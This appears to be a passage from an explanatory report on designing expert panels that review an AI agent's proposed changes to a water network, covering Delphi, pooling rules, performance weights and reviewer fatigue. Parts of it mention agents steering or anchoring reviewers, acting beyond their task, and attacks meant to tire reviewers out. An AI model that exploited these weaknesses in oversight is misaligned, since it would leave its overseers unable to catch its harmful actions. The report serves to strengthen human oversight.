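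### Why the agent should not get a vote

A consultation point exists to catch the agent's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse than advice and 17.2 points worse than a person alone, because the AI has a vote in the tree and it takes two people to overturn that vote.

This would be a serious fault in the water network, because the agent always favours its own proposal. A harmful change would go ahead unless two experts in a row objected. If, as assumed earlier, 15% of harmful changes fool every expert and each expert recognises 85% of the rest, the tree would stop only 61% of harmful changes, while a majority vote of three experts would stop 80%. The company should have its experts judge separately, as the tree does, but leave out the agent's vote.

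It should also hold back the agent's recommendation until the experts have answered. In the pooled data, advice made people 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the recommendation first would be worthwhile if both kinds of error cost the same, but a harmful change costs the company $400,000 and a good one is worth only $10,000. If 2% of changes are harmful and seeing the recommendation lowered the share of them that the panel stops by 5.3 points, the company would lose $424 per consultation. To make up for that, the panel would have to cut the share of good changes it refuses from 5% to about 0.7%.

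### What an independent case file contains

The experts can't judge a flow reversal without knowing somebody is considering one, so the company can't hide the proposal completely. But the case file can list the reversal next to the alternatives, such as leaving the valves shut or sending water tankers, without marking which one the agent prefers. Separate software should fill in the file from the sensors and maintenance records. The agent may add facts under its own name, but it should not be able to delete or rewrite anything.

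Rowe and Wright's advice on wording questions carries over well to such a file, which should contain:

- **The options, described from both sides.** People choose differently when they read that 60% will survive than when they read that 40% will die. The file should therefore state how many households would keep their supply and how many might get brown water.
- **Measurements instead of conclusions.** Each reading needs its time and place, and the file should list what is missing or out of date. "The main is clean" is a conclusion, while "last sampled in March 2024, 3 mg of sediment per litre" lets the expert decide.
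- **The record of similar changes.** People tend to treat each case as unique. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or more, although only about a third of new businesses survive. An engineer should see how often reversals in similar mains have discoloured the water.
- **A precise question about frequency.** "In how many of 100 reversals like this one would the water exceed the legal limit for cloudiness within 48 hours?" is better than "Is this safe?" If the file asks about several outcomes that exclude one another, the software should check that the answers add up to 100, because people's answers often add up to more.

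The file should leave out emotive words and irrelevant detail, since readers tend to assume that everything in a question matters. An engineer with twenty minutes needs the relevant data in the file, and the historical rate is a much better anchor than the agent's opinion. In their Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues feared that past data would anchor the answers. They included it only where it was public and they needed it to make a question clear, but their participants had two weeks to look things up.

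### Delphi, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of a meeting without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The final result is the average or median of the last answers. In the classical version:

1. The experts say which issues matter, and a facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire.
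2. Each expert answers the questionnaire privately with numbers. The facilitator calculates the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts see this summary and may change their answers. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the middle half to explain why, still anonymously.
4. The facilitator circulates the new summary and the reasons, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing much.

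The rounds stop when the experts' answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree. If two experts have good reasons for different answers, further rounds would only put pressure on them to conform. Rowe and Wright think three rounds with a structured questionnaire are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth. Experts also drop out as the rounds go on.

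The reasons seem to matter more than the numbers. Suppose five experts estimate how many of 100 such reversals would breach the limit, and answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 30. If they see only the median of 2, the person who said 30 may lose confidence and move toward it. If they also read "a crew replaced a valve upstream last week and a lot of sediment came out", the other four can learn from it. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright compared feedback of reasons, feedback of averages and no feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but theirs was the only group whose changes tended to be improvements. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend showing the average and everyone's reasons, because people with the same number may have reached it in different ways.

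In their review of the experiments, Delphi did better than simply averaging separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than open discussion in five studies and worse in one, with two ties and one study in which the better method depended on the task. These counts overstate the evidence, because only five of the 12 studies reported statistically significant gains, and two of those five may describe the same data. Delphi also had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Compared with the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, talk, and estimate privately again, Delphi did better in one study and worse in two, and three studies found no real difference.

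Most of the experiments also used a very simple kind of Delphi, with students instead of experts, general-knowledge questions, and feedback that gave averages without reasons. They may therefore understate what Delphi can do. They may also understate what a committee can do, since real colleagues care about the result and know whose opinion to trust on which subject.

Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi improved forecasts of when something would happen but not of whether it would, and the water company mostly asks whether something will happen. Sniezek found no gain in panels whose members all had the same information. A second round is therefore most useful when the company's experts know things that are not in the case file, because otherwise they will have little to teach one another.

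### The IDEA protocol on the Great Barrier Reef

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that lets experts talk to each other. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and answer privately, discuss the anonymous answers, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using the protocol to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work.

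For each question, the expert gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The analyst then rescales the bounds to a common confidence level, such as 80%. If an engineer's best estimate of peak cloudiness is 1 unit, with bounds of 0.6 and 2 and 50% confidence, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best estimate by 80/50. This gives an 80% interval of 0.36 to 2.6, which the engineer can correct in the second round. Letting people choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, according to earlier research that Hemming and colleagues cite.

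In the reef study, researchers divided 76 participants at random into eight groups and asked them about 14 future events. The researchers could later check only 13 of these, because the method of reporting stranded turtles changed during the study. Participants had two weeks to give their first answers and ten days to discuss them by email. The whole exercise took five weeks, and only 58 people finished it.

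Of the 44 participants who changed any of their best estimates after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less accurate. Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated the density of coral-eating starfish on a reef at 60 per survey tow, then corrected it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% of the time after it.

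The benefit to the groups' best estimates was small. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but when a group's estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so the gains might have come just from answering a second time. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of people following the crowd, and participants typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates.

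### Does seeing other people's answers do harm?

In an experiment with 144 people, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*) found that seeing others' estimates made people's answers more alike and made them more confident, but didn't make the group more accurate. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would then trust the panel more for no good reason. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*) found the experiment's result surprising, because earlier Delphi research had found that feedback improved accuracy.

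In 2017 Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported a more favourable result. According to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, they found that social influence made both individuals and the group average more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that groups were more likely to get worse when a few central people had much more influence than the rest.

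Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six played an estimation game. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw others' answers, and to 9.8 after another round. But individuals can improve just by moving towards the average. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the average doesn't change, and a company that uses it gains nothing.

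The spread of the first answers also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They model the group's revised estimate as

*ω* × (one person's estimate) + (1 − *ω*) × (the average of everyone's),

where *ω* is the extra influence of one person, who could be anyone in the group. Suppose the true cloudiness is 2 units and five experts say 1, 1, 2, 2 and 40. The plain average is 9.2. If one of them has an *ω* of one third, the result is between 6.5 and 6.8 in four cases out of five, because that person pulls the group away from the wild guess. In the fifth case the influential person is the one who said 40, and the result is 19.5. In the experiments, concentrated influence did tend to help when a few estimates were far too high, and to harm when the estimates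 had no such long tail. The company doesn't need a dominant expert to deal with wild guesses, however, since the median of these five answers is already 2.

Letting experts see each other's answers is riskier when they vote than when their estimates are averaged. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) found that exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate while moving its yes-or-no vote further towards the wrong answer. Suppose the legal limit is 4 units, the truth is 4.2, and five experts say 1, 3, 3.8, 4.4 and 4.6. After seeing the others' numbers, they say 2.5, 3.3, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.6. The average has improved from 3.4 to 3.6, but the number of experts who correctly predict a breach has fallen from two to one. An initial majority usually grows, and nobody knows in advance whether it is right. The company should therefore keep the first answers on record and shouldn't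 count a larger majority in the second round as new evidence.

### Adding an AI to the panel

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to small panels of experts. They first had it answer questions that six published expert statements had already settled, and limited it to public sources from before each statement. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions according to the paper's results section, but the discussion section gives 84% of 32. They then put 20 questions about insomnia to the model and to six sleep specialists, none of whom saw the others' answers. The model took the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a newer type of sleeping drug, which the model endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data.

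In the last stage, panels of six experts answered about 300 questions on endurance and strength training. The experts often argued from experience or from what was practical, while the model's answers relied mainly on published evidence and expressed uncertainty less often. In both fields, the sixth expert added no new line of reasoning.

The study measured agreement with experts rather than accuracy, and an AI that repeats the profession's view will also repeat its mistakes. The published statements may have been in the model's training data, and telling it to use only older sources would not remove their influence. One facilitator ran the panels, classified the reasons and decided what counted as consensus. On strength training, 94 of 159 items counted as "conditional consensus", meaning that experts gave different ratings but the facilitator judged their reasons compatible. Google funded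 the work. There was only one round, whereas in a normal Delphi the experts would revise their answers after seeing one another's.

Gemini also helped write the training questionnaires. An AI that drafts the questions can steer a panel even if nobody sees its answers. The water company could use a model to search the literature for a case file, but people should write the questions.

### A consultation within an hour

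A second round with three experts would cost the company about $1,600 more, including the delay. At a 2% risk of harm, each extra percentage point of harmful changes stopped is worth $80, so the second round would have to raise the share of harmful changes stopped from 80% to 100% to pay for itself through prevented harm alone. If a harmful change would cost $4 million, two extra points would be enough. The company should therefore usually use one round for urgent decisions, and a second only when the experts disagree and the stakes are high.

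1. **Minutes 0 to 5.** Separate software builds the case file and sends it to three experts. The file leaves out the agent's preference, risk estimate and reasons.
2. **Minutes 5 to 25.** Each expert answers alone, with estimates of the relevant quantities, the number of harmful outcomes in 100 such changes, the main reason, and anything important that the file lacks.
3. **Minutes 25 to 30.** The software locks the answers. If all three put the risk on the same side of the limit that managers set beforehand, or if the stakes are ordinary, it pools them at once.
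4. **Minutes 30 to 50.** Otherwise the experts see one another's numbers and reasons without names, and then the agent's reasons, labelled as such. The software passes on the experts' own words, so that the agent cannot paraphrase them. Each expert then gives a final answer privately, with a reason for any change.
5. **Minutes 50 to 60.** The software pools the final answers and stores both sets. If the experts regularly move towards the agent in the second round, the company can check whether they were right to.

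### A consultation that may take a week

A plan to change the chlorine dose for a whole summer can wait a week, so the company has time to find out what it has forgotten to ask and to collect data that would replace some of the experts' guesses. It should invite about seven experts to finish with five, since about a quarter of the reef study's participants dropped out.

1. **Day 1.** The experts say separately what could go wrong and what they would need to know. A facilitator who has not seen the agent's recommendation turns this into a few precise questions and orders any useful samples.
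2. **Days 2 and 3.** The experts study the case file and give private estimates with bounds, a confidence level and reasons.
3. **Day 4.** The facilitator circulates all the answers and reasons without names, together with the agent's analysis. The experts discuss them in writing, under code names, to clear up misunderstandings and test the evidence. The facilitator asks the highest and the lowest to explain themselves and does not press for agreement.
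4. **Day 5.** Everyone answers again in private. If the answers have barely moved, the facilitator stops there, even if they are far apart.
5. **Days 6 and 7.** The facilitator holds a third round only if answers are still shifting or a new sample result has arrived, and then pools the latest answers. Experts who dropped out after the first round don't count, because including their old answers made the reef groups slightly less accurate.

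## Combining the answers into one decision

The software has to turn the experts' answers into a single decision about the valves. Suppose a technician who knows the district puts the chance of harm from the flow reversal at 0.5%, the chemist at 2% and the engineer at 8%. As before, the company should refuse any change whose chance of harm is above about 2.4%, which is $10,000/($10,000 + $400,000). Two of the estimates are below that limit and one is far above it.

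### Pooling probabilities

The simplest pooling rule is an average. If expert *i* states a probability *pᵢ* and has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

*P* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

Another rule averages log-odds. It converts each probability to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages the results and converts the average back into a probability. The three experts' log-odds are −5.29, −3.89 and −2.44, which average −3.88, or a probability of 2.0%. A third rule takes the median.

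| Pooling rule | Pooled chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 3.5% | Refuse |
| Average, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.7% | Approve |
| Average log-odds, equal weights | 2.0% | Approve |
| Median | 2.0% | Approve |

The rules make different assumptions about why the experts disagree. If one of the three is right and the company has no idea which, the chance of harm is 3.5%. If all three are judging the same risk, and each is as likely to give double the true odds as half, their errors tend to cancel on the log-odds scale and 2.0% is the better estimate. The company often won't know which assumption is closer to the truth. When it can't tell, it should refuse the change, because approving it would lose $4,350 on average if the chance of harm is 3.5%, while refusing it would forgo only $1,800 on average if the chance is 2.0%.

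Extreme answers also affect the two averaging methods differently. With a plain average and equal weights, any one of three experts can stop a change by answering above 7.3%, even if the other two answer zero. With averaged log-odds, one very low answer can get a change approved. If the experts answer 0.01%, 5% and 8%, the averaged log-odds give 0.8%, although two of the three think the change is far too risky. The plain average gives 4.3%. A company that loses much more from a missed harm than from a missed opportunity should therefore average the probabilities.

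None of these rules can add up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 2% of such changes do harm, and that the technician and the chemist each know a different fact that doubles the odds of harm. Each will answer about 4%, and every rule in the table will give about 4%, but someone who knew both facts would answer about 7.5%. This is a good argument for letting experts exchange their reasons before the software pools their final answers.

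### Pooling estimates of quantities

For a quantity such as peak cloudiness, the software can turn each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution and average the distributions. Or it can average the percentiles (also called quantiles) directly, which is easier and very common.

Suppose the technician thinks the main is clean and expects a peak between 0.5 and 1 unit, while the engineer thinks it is full of sediment and expects 6 to 8. Averaging their quantiles gives an interval of 3.25 to 4.5, but both experts consider a peak in that range very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives an interval from about 0.5 to 8, with very little probability in the middle and about a 50% chance that the peak exceeds the legal limit of 4 units. Cooke and colleagues call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake", although they note that some researchers recommend it.

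The trouble is that the width of the pooled interval is just the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their intervals are. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the mathematical reason. Let *F* and *G* be two experts' cumulative distributions, with densities *f* and *g*. Averaging quantiles produces a distribution *H*, with density *h*, such that for every *q* between 0 and 1

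*H*⁻¹(*q*) = ½[*F*⁻¹(*q*) + *G*⁻¹(*q*)].

Differentiating both sides gives

1/*h* = ½(1/*f* + 1/*g*),

where each density is taken at its own distribution's *q*-th quantile. The pooled density is therefore a harmonic mean of the experts' densities, and the experts' disagreement about location does not spread it out.

In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, averaging the experts' quantiles gave a statistical accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.001 in nine. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gave a score below 0.05 in only one study, even though most individual experts score below 0.05. Averaging distributions corrects much of the experts' overconfidence because several narrow intervals in different places combine into a wide one.

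Averaging distributions also helps when the company needs only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues describe a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights.

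### How the Classical Model sets weights

Performance weights come from the experts' scores on calibration questions. In the Classical Model, as Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets it out, an expert's weight before scaling is

statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise.

The software then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose the three experts have the following scores.

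| | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, *α* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.498 | 80% | 81% |
| Chemist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.120 | 19% | 19% |
| Engineer | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 1% | 0% |

To choose the cut-off *α*, the software tries every value that would change who is included. It keeps the value whose pooled distribution has the highest product of accuracy and informativeness on the calibration questions. Here that means comparing the technician alone, the technician with the chemist, and all three. In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts get the highest expected weight in the long run by stating what they really believe.

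Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that give the best pooled score, because those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did and because experts might skew their answers to get the result they want.

A variant called item weights uses each expert's informativeness on the question at hand instead of the average over all questions. Experts can then reduce their own influence on a question they know little about by giving a wide interval. According to Cooke, anecdotal evidence suggests that this works better as experts get more training in giving probabilities.

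The weights can be very lopsided. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the version with item weights gave all the weight to a single expert. A low weight doesn't mean that an expert is poor, because the cut-off often drops good experts whose answers add little to the others'. But a company that consults three people and uses one answer loses most of the protection of a panel.

### Performance weights on new questions

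Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions that set the weights. This shows little, because the software set the cut-off to do well on those questions. The true answers to a study's real questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used the calibration questions for a fairer test. They set the weights on 80% of them, scored the pooled answers on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions).

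Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights scored higher in 42, which would happen by chance less than one time in five million.

The whole gain from performance weights comes from narrower distributions. In the larger set, statistical accuracy on held-out questions averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so the loss in accuracy is modest. In the 33 studies, performance weights roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to 90% intervals about half as long.

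Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. A much narrower estimate is probably worth losing a little accuracy when the company is choosing how long to flush a main, but when it is deciding whether to risk a $400,000 harm, an interval that is too narrow may leave out the harmful outcome. The combined score doesn't distinguish between these uses. The studies are therefore strong evidence that performance weights produce narrower estimates of quantities, but weak evidence that the weights would help a panel stop more harmful changes. The studies also didn't test yes-or-no probabilities.

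Performance weights help most when the panel includes at least one very good expert. In studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the combined score on held-out questions was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. In the other studies, it was 1.2 times as high. The worst result in Colson and Cooke's data came from San Diego, a study of surgical procedures in which the best expert had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03. Performance weights scored better than equal weights there on the full set of questions, but less than half as well on held-out questions.

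### The case for equal weights

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method does well on new questions and whether it rewards experts for answering each question honestly. He tested the first by removing one calibration question at a time, calculating the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

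Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that removing one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because each removal shifts weight towards experts who answered that question badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail and uses the remaining tosses to predict it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%.

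The argument is sound, and a similar bias probably affects Colson and Cooke's own splits, which would make performance weights look slightly worse than they are. In 2008, Cooke instead split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons from 13 studies. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, removed one question at a time in 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that figures in their earlier work differ widely from the published ones.

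Clemen's question about honesty is harder to dismiss. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain all ten true values, five below the medians and five above. The expert's statistical accuracy is only 0.55, because a perfectly calibrated expert should miss about one in ten. If the expert is certain of one answer, they could deliberately give an interval that excludes it and raise the score to 0.68. The Classical Model rewards honesty over a long series of questions, but not on each one. This is another reason to use questions whose answers the experts don't know.

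Critics also point out that the weights are unstable. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. Cooke and colleagues give a more extreme example from a study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 questions. They calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 sets in all. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues concede that the held-out tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

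Some of an expert's apparent skill may come from the choice of questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in this position, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This suggests that nearly all experts misjudge some questions, which no weighting can correct. But the 2% figure understates how much experts differ in calibration, because an expert who misses equally often in both directions has the same average position as one who never misses. The shuffling test described earlier is better evidence that some experts are consistently better than others.

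Economists who combine forecasts have long found that carefully estimated weights often do no better than a simple average, because the estimates can be wrong. If two experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 increase the error variance by 16% compared with equal weights. But if one expert's error variance is four times the other's, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and equal weights increase the variance by 56%. Performance weights are therefore worth using when experts differ a lot in accuracy and the company has enough questions to measure the difference.

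In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a task force on healthcare decisions compared five protocols, of which only Cooke's relies on performance weights. The protocol of Britain's Medical Research Council uses equal weights unless the analyst can justify something else. The task force also warns that performance weights may favour experts who are well informed but biased. For example, an engineer with a stake in the project might do very well on questions about routine flushing and still understate the project's risk.

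### Correcting an expert's known bias

Weighting reduces the influence of an expert who is often wrong. If the expert's errors are predictable, the company can do better by correcting the answers. Suppose the engineer's record shows that harm follows only 4% of the time when the engineer says 8%. Replacing the 8% with 4% lowers the equal-weight average from 3.5% to 2.2%, and the company would approve the change.

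Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, studied a system that learns such corrections while it decides whom to ask. At each step, it has its own prediction *h* and can pay for the answer *M* of one expert. Before it sees that answer, it has to fix a correction function Δ. Its final prediction is

*M* + Δ(*M* − *h*).

In the experiments, the correction Δ was a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias, stretch or shrink the expert's disagreement with the system, and adjust large disagreements differently from small ones. The system fits one correction to each expert's own record and another to all the experts' records, then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. The shared correction helps with new experts, who have short records.

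A system that learns this way can stop consulting an expert too early. If a weather model always forecasts three degrees too warm, its first answers look useless, but they may become very accurate once the system learns to subtract three. Montreuil and colleagues therefore designed their algorithm to rate experts more favorably while their corrected accuracy is uncertain. They proved that, under assumptions about how the best corrections and their errors depend on the situation, the average performance gap per step between their system and an ideal one approaches zero.

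On four data series, three of them real temperature or weather records, the method's total cost was 2–7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. The experts were simulated sensors and machine-learning models, whose biases are probably much steadier than people's. For example, an engineer who learns that the company halves every estimate may start doubling their own.

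The water company would also face two problems that did not arise in the experiments. The system in the experiments received the outcome after every prediction, but the company sees no outcomes for refused changes. Its corrections would therefore push careful experts' estimates too low. The formula also compares the expert's answer with the system's prediction, which would let the agent influence how the company interprets its experts' answers. The historical rate for similar changes would be a safer reference point.

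It is a good rule for any company to decide how it will correct an answer before the answer arrives, so that a manager can't choose a correction that gives a convenient result. The company also needs a long record of answers and outcomes. To tell reliably whether harm follows an answer of 8% in 8% or 4% of cases, it would need roughly 180 such answers with known outcomes.

### Votes and vetoes

Some companies will prefer a vote, which is easier to explain. With an odd number of experts who all use the same limit, a majority vote gives the same decision as comparing the median estimate with that limit. If the median is below the 2.4% limit, most of the estimates are too. The result doesn't depend on how far above the limit the engineer's 8% is.

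A stricter voting rule misses fewer harmful changes but refuses more good ones. The term "unanimity" can be confusing because it could mean that every expert must approve a change, which gives each of them a veto, or that every expert must object to block it, which makes refusals very rare.

Suppose, as before, that 15% of harmful changes look safe to every expert, and that each expert recognises 85% of the other harmful changes. Suppose also that each expert independently objects to 13.5% of the changes that look safe. A majority of three then refuses 5% of good changes, as the company's panel does. The last two columns show the average result per consultation after subtracting its $1,600 cost.

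| The company refuses if | Harmful changes stopped | Good changes refused | Result at 2% risk | Result at 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one expert objects | 90% | 35% | $3,900 | $1,200 |
| At least two object | 81% | 5% | $6,200 | $900 |
| All three object | 52% | 0.2% | $4,400 | −$7,700 |

A majority vote is best for ordinary changes, but a veto is better once the risk is above about 7.4%. The company could therefore require unanimous approval only for its riskiest types of change. Those panels should be small, because giving each of five experts a veto would stop 52% of good changes. The company should also ask experts who object for a probability and a reason, so that others can check the objection.

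### When the experts strongly disagree

Pooling the answers into a single number hides disagreement. Answers of 0.5%, 2% and 8% have the same average as three answers of 3.5%, but the company should treat them differently. If each expert is equally likely to be right and a hydrant sample would show which one is, the sample is worth up to $3,250. The company would refuse without the sample, but would go ahead if the sample showed that the technician or the chemist was right. If all three experts said 3.5%, their answers would give the company no such reason to expect a sample to change its decision.

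Disagreement matters only if it could affect the decision. Answers of 0.01% and 0.5% differ by a factor of fifty, but both are far below the limit. The company can have its software apply several pooling rules to every set of answers and flag cases where they lead to different decisions. The company should still choose in advance which rule determines the decision, because someone who chose after seeing the answers could pick the rule that gives the result they want.

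When a case is flagged, somebody should first check that the experts answered the same question, since one may have meant any discolouration and another a breach of the legal limit. The experts can then exchange reasons, and the agent can order the measurement that would best distinguish between their views. If they still disagree when time runs out, the company should apply its usual rule and record the individual answers next to the pooled one. It may also find a smaller, reversible step, such as opening the valves partway for an hour.

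Pressing the experts to agree would be a mistake. Soares and colleagues note that consensus methods can make the final distribution too narrow, while pooling separate answers gives a wider distribution when the experts disagree. They consider consensus less suitable when the decision maker wants to know whether more research is needed, but useful where broad acceptance matters, as in public health policy.

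### Why value judgments need different treatment

Averaging forecasts works because there is a true answer, and errors on either side of it can cancel. The question of how much brown water a household should have to put up with has no true answer of that kind. Calibration questions can't show who is right about it, so performance weights make no sense either.

If experts vote on what to do, their values affect the result. Suppose two experts put the risk at 1% but would accept no more than 0.5%, and a third puts it at 2% but would accept 5%. They vote two to one against the change, although all three put the risk below the managers' limit of 2.4%. Asking the experts only for probabilities avoids this.

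That limit may matter more than the pooling rule. If the managers decided that a day of brown water was as bad as losing $800,000, the limit would fall to about 1.2%, and every rule in the first table would lead to a refusal. Experts can help the managers set the limit by describing the consequences, such as which households would be affected and whether any include dialysis patients. If the people affected disagree about the limit, they need a political process in which each has a fair say. Soares and colleagues call equal weighting "intrinsically egalitarian". That is a good reason to give citizens equal votes, but equal weights for forecasts are justified only by how well they work.

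### Which rule to use

If the company has fewer than about ten calibration questions per expert, it should weight the experts equally, because performance weights would depend too much on which questions it happened to ask. It should average the experts' probabilities for yes-or-no questions and their whole distributions for quantities.

With ten to a few dozen questions, the company should calculate performance weights and test them on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might return to equal weights if the performance weights fail this test. If they pass and at least one expert has a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the company can use the performance weights for quantities. For the probability of harm, it would be safer to average the equal and performance weights. In the example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives a 2.6% probability of harm, so the company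 would still refuse the change.

With hundreds of scored answers per expert, the company can correct each expert's bias and set separate weights for each type of decision. It should fix the corrections and weights at the start of a quarter, then compare them with equal weights on the outcomes that arrive during that quarter. This is a better test than any split of old questions. For the probability of harm, the company should count harmful outcomes as well as answers when judging whether it has enough data. Harmful outcomes are so rare that it may be able to weight its experts' estimates of cloudiness years before their estimates of harm.

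## Workload, waiting and what the answer obliges the system to do

With 200 consultations a month and three experts on each panel, the water company needs 600 answers a month, or 15 from each of the 40 people on its roster. If each answer takes the twenty minutes that the one-hour procedure allows, each expert spends five hours a month answering. Second rounds add to this, but the total is still modest.

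Being available takes much more time than answering. The network runs day and night, so keeping three experts on duty takes 2,160 hours a month, or 54 per expert. The 600 answers take only 200 of those hours. Without a duty rota, the company depends on who happens to be free. If each expert is reachable 70% of the time, all three members of a panel will answer in only 34% of consultations. Inviting five and using the first three answers raises this to 84%, though it favours people who answer quickly.

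Some experts will also be much busier than the average. If every panel needs a chemist and the roster has only five, each chemist has to give 40 answers a month. Consultations come in clusters too. If a storm produces 30 in a day, each of the three experts on duty has ten hours of questions to answer.

### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other approval requests. An automated check refused 89% of the same commands, however long the session. Fatigue could explain the decline among testers, but those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Among real users, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches approval requests off.

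*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports cover only things that went wrong, so they don't show how often review prevents harm.

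Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about which actions their agent had to ask about. Their agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which the participants had personally approved. These participants saw fewer requests for such actions than the other groups did, but approved a larger share of them.

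*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that asks more can end up with worse oversight. This comes from modelling, not from a study of people, but the water company's figures show how it could happen. Suppose the company sends its experts another 200 changes a month, each with a 1% chance of harm, on top of the current 200 at 2%. If the experts stay as alert as before, the extra consultations gain the company about $221,000 a month. If the doubled load means they stop only 70% of harmful changes instead of 80%, the company loses about $19,000 a month, because the experts also miss more of the harmful changes among the original 200.

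An expert who gives 15 answers a month handles far fewer requests than a programmer who clicks through 50 in an afternoon, so the figures from programming probably exaggerate the problem for the company. But harmful changes are rare enough that the experts may still become less vigilant, a risk the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also describes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and audits, because these still work when a reviewer's judgment has worsened. The company could limit each expert to six answers per shift and send further requests to reserves. It should also limit how many requests the agent can make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

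### Several agents sharing one person

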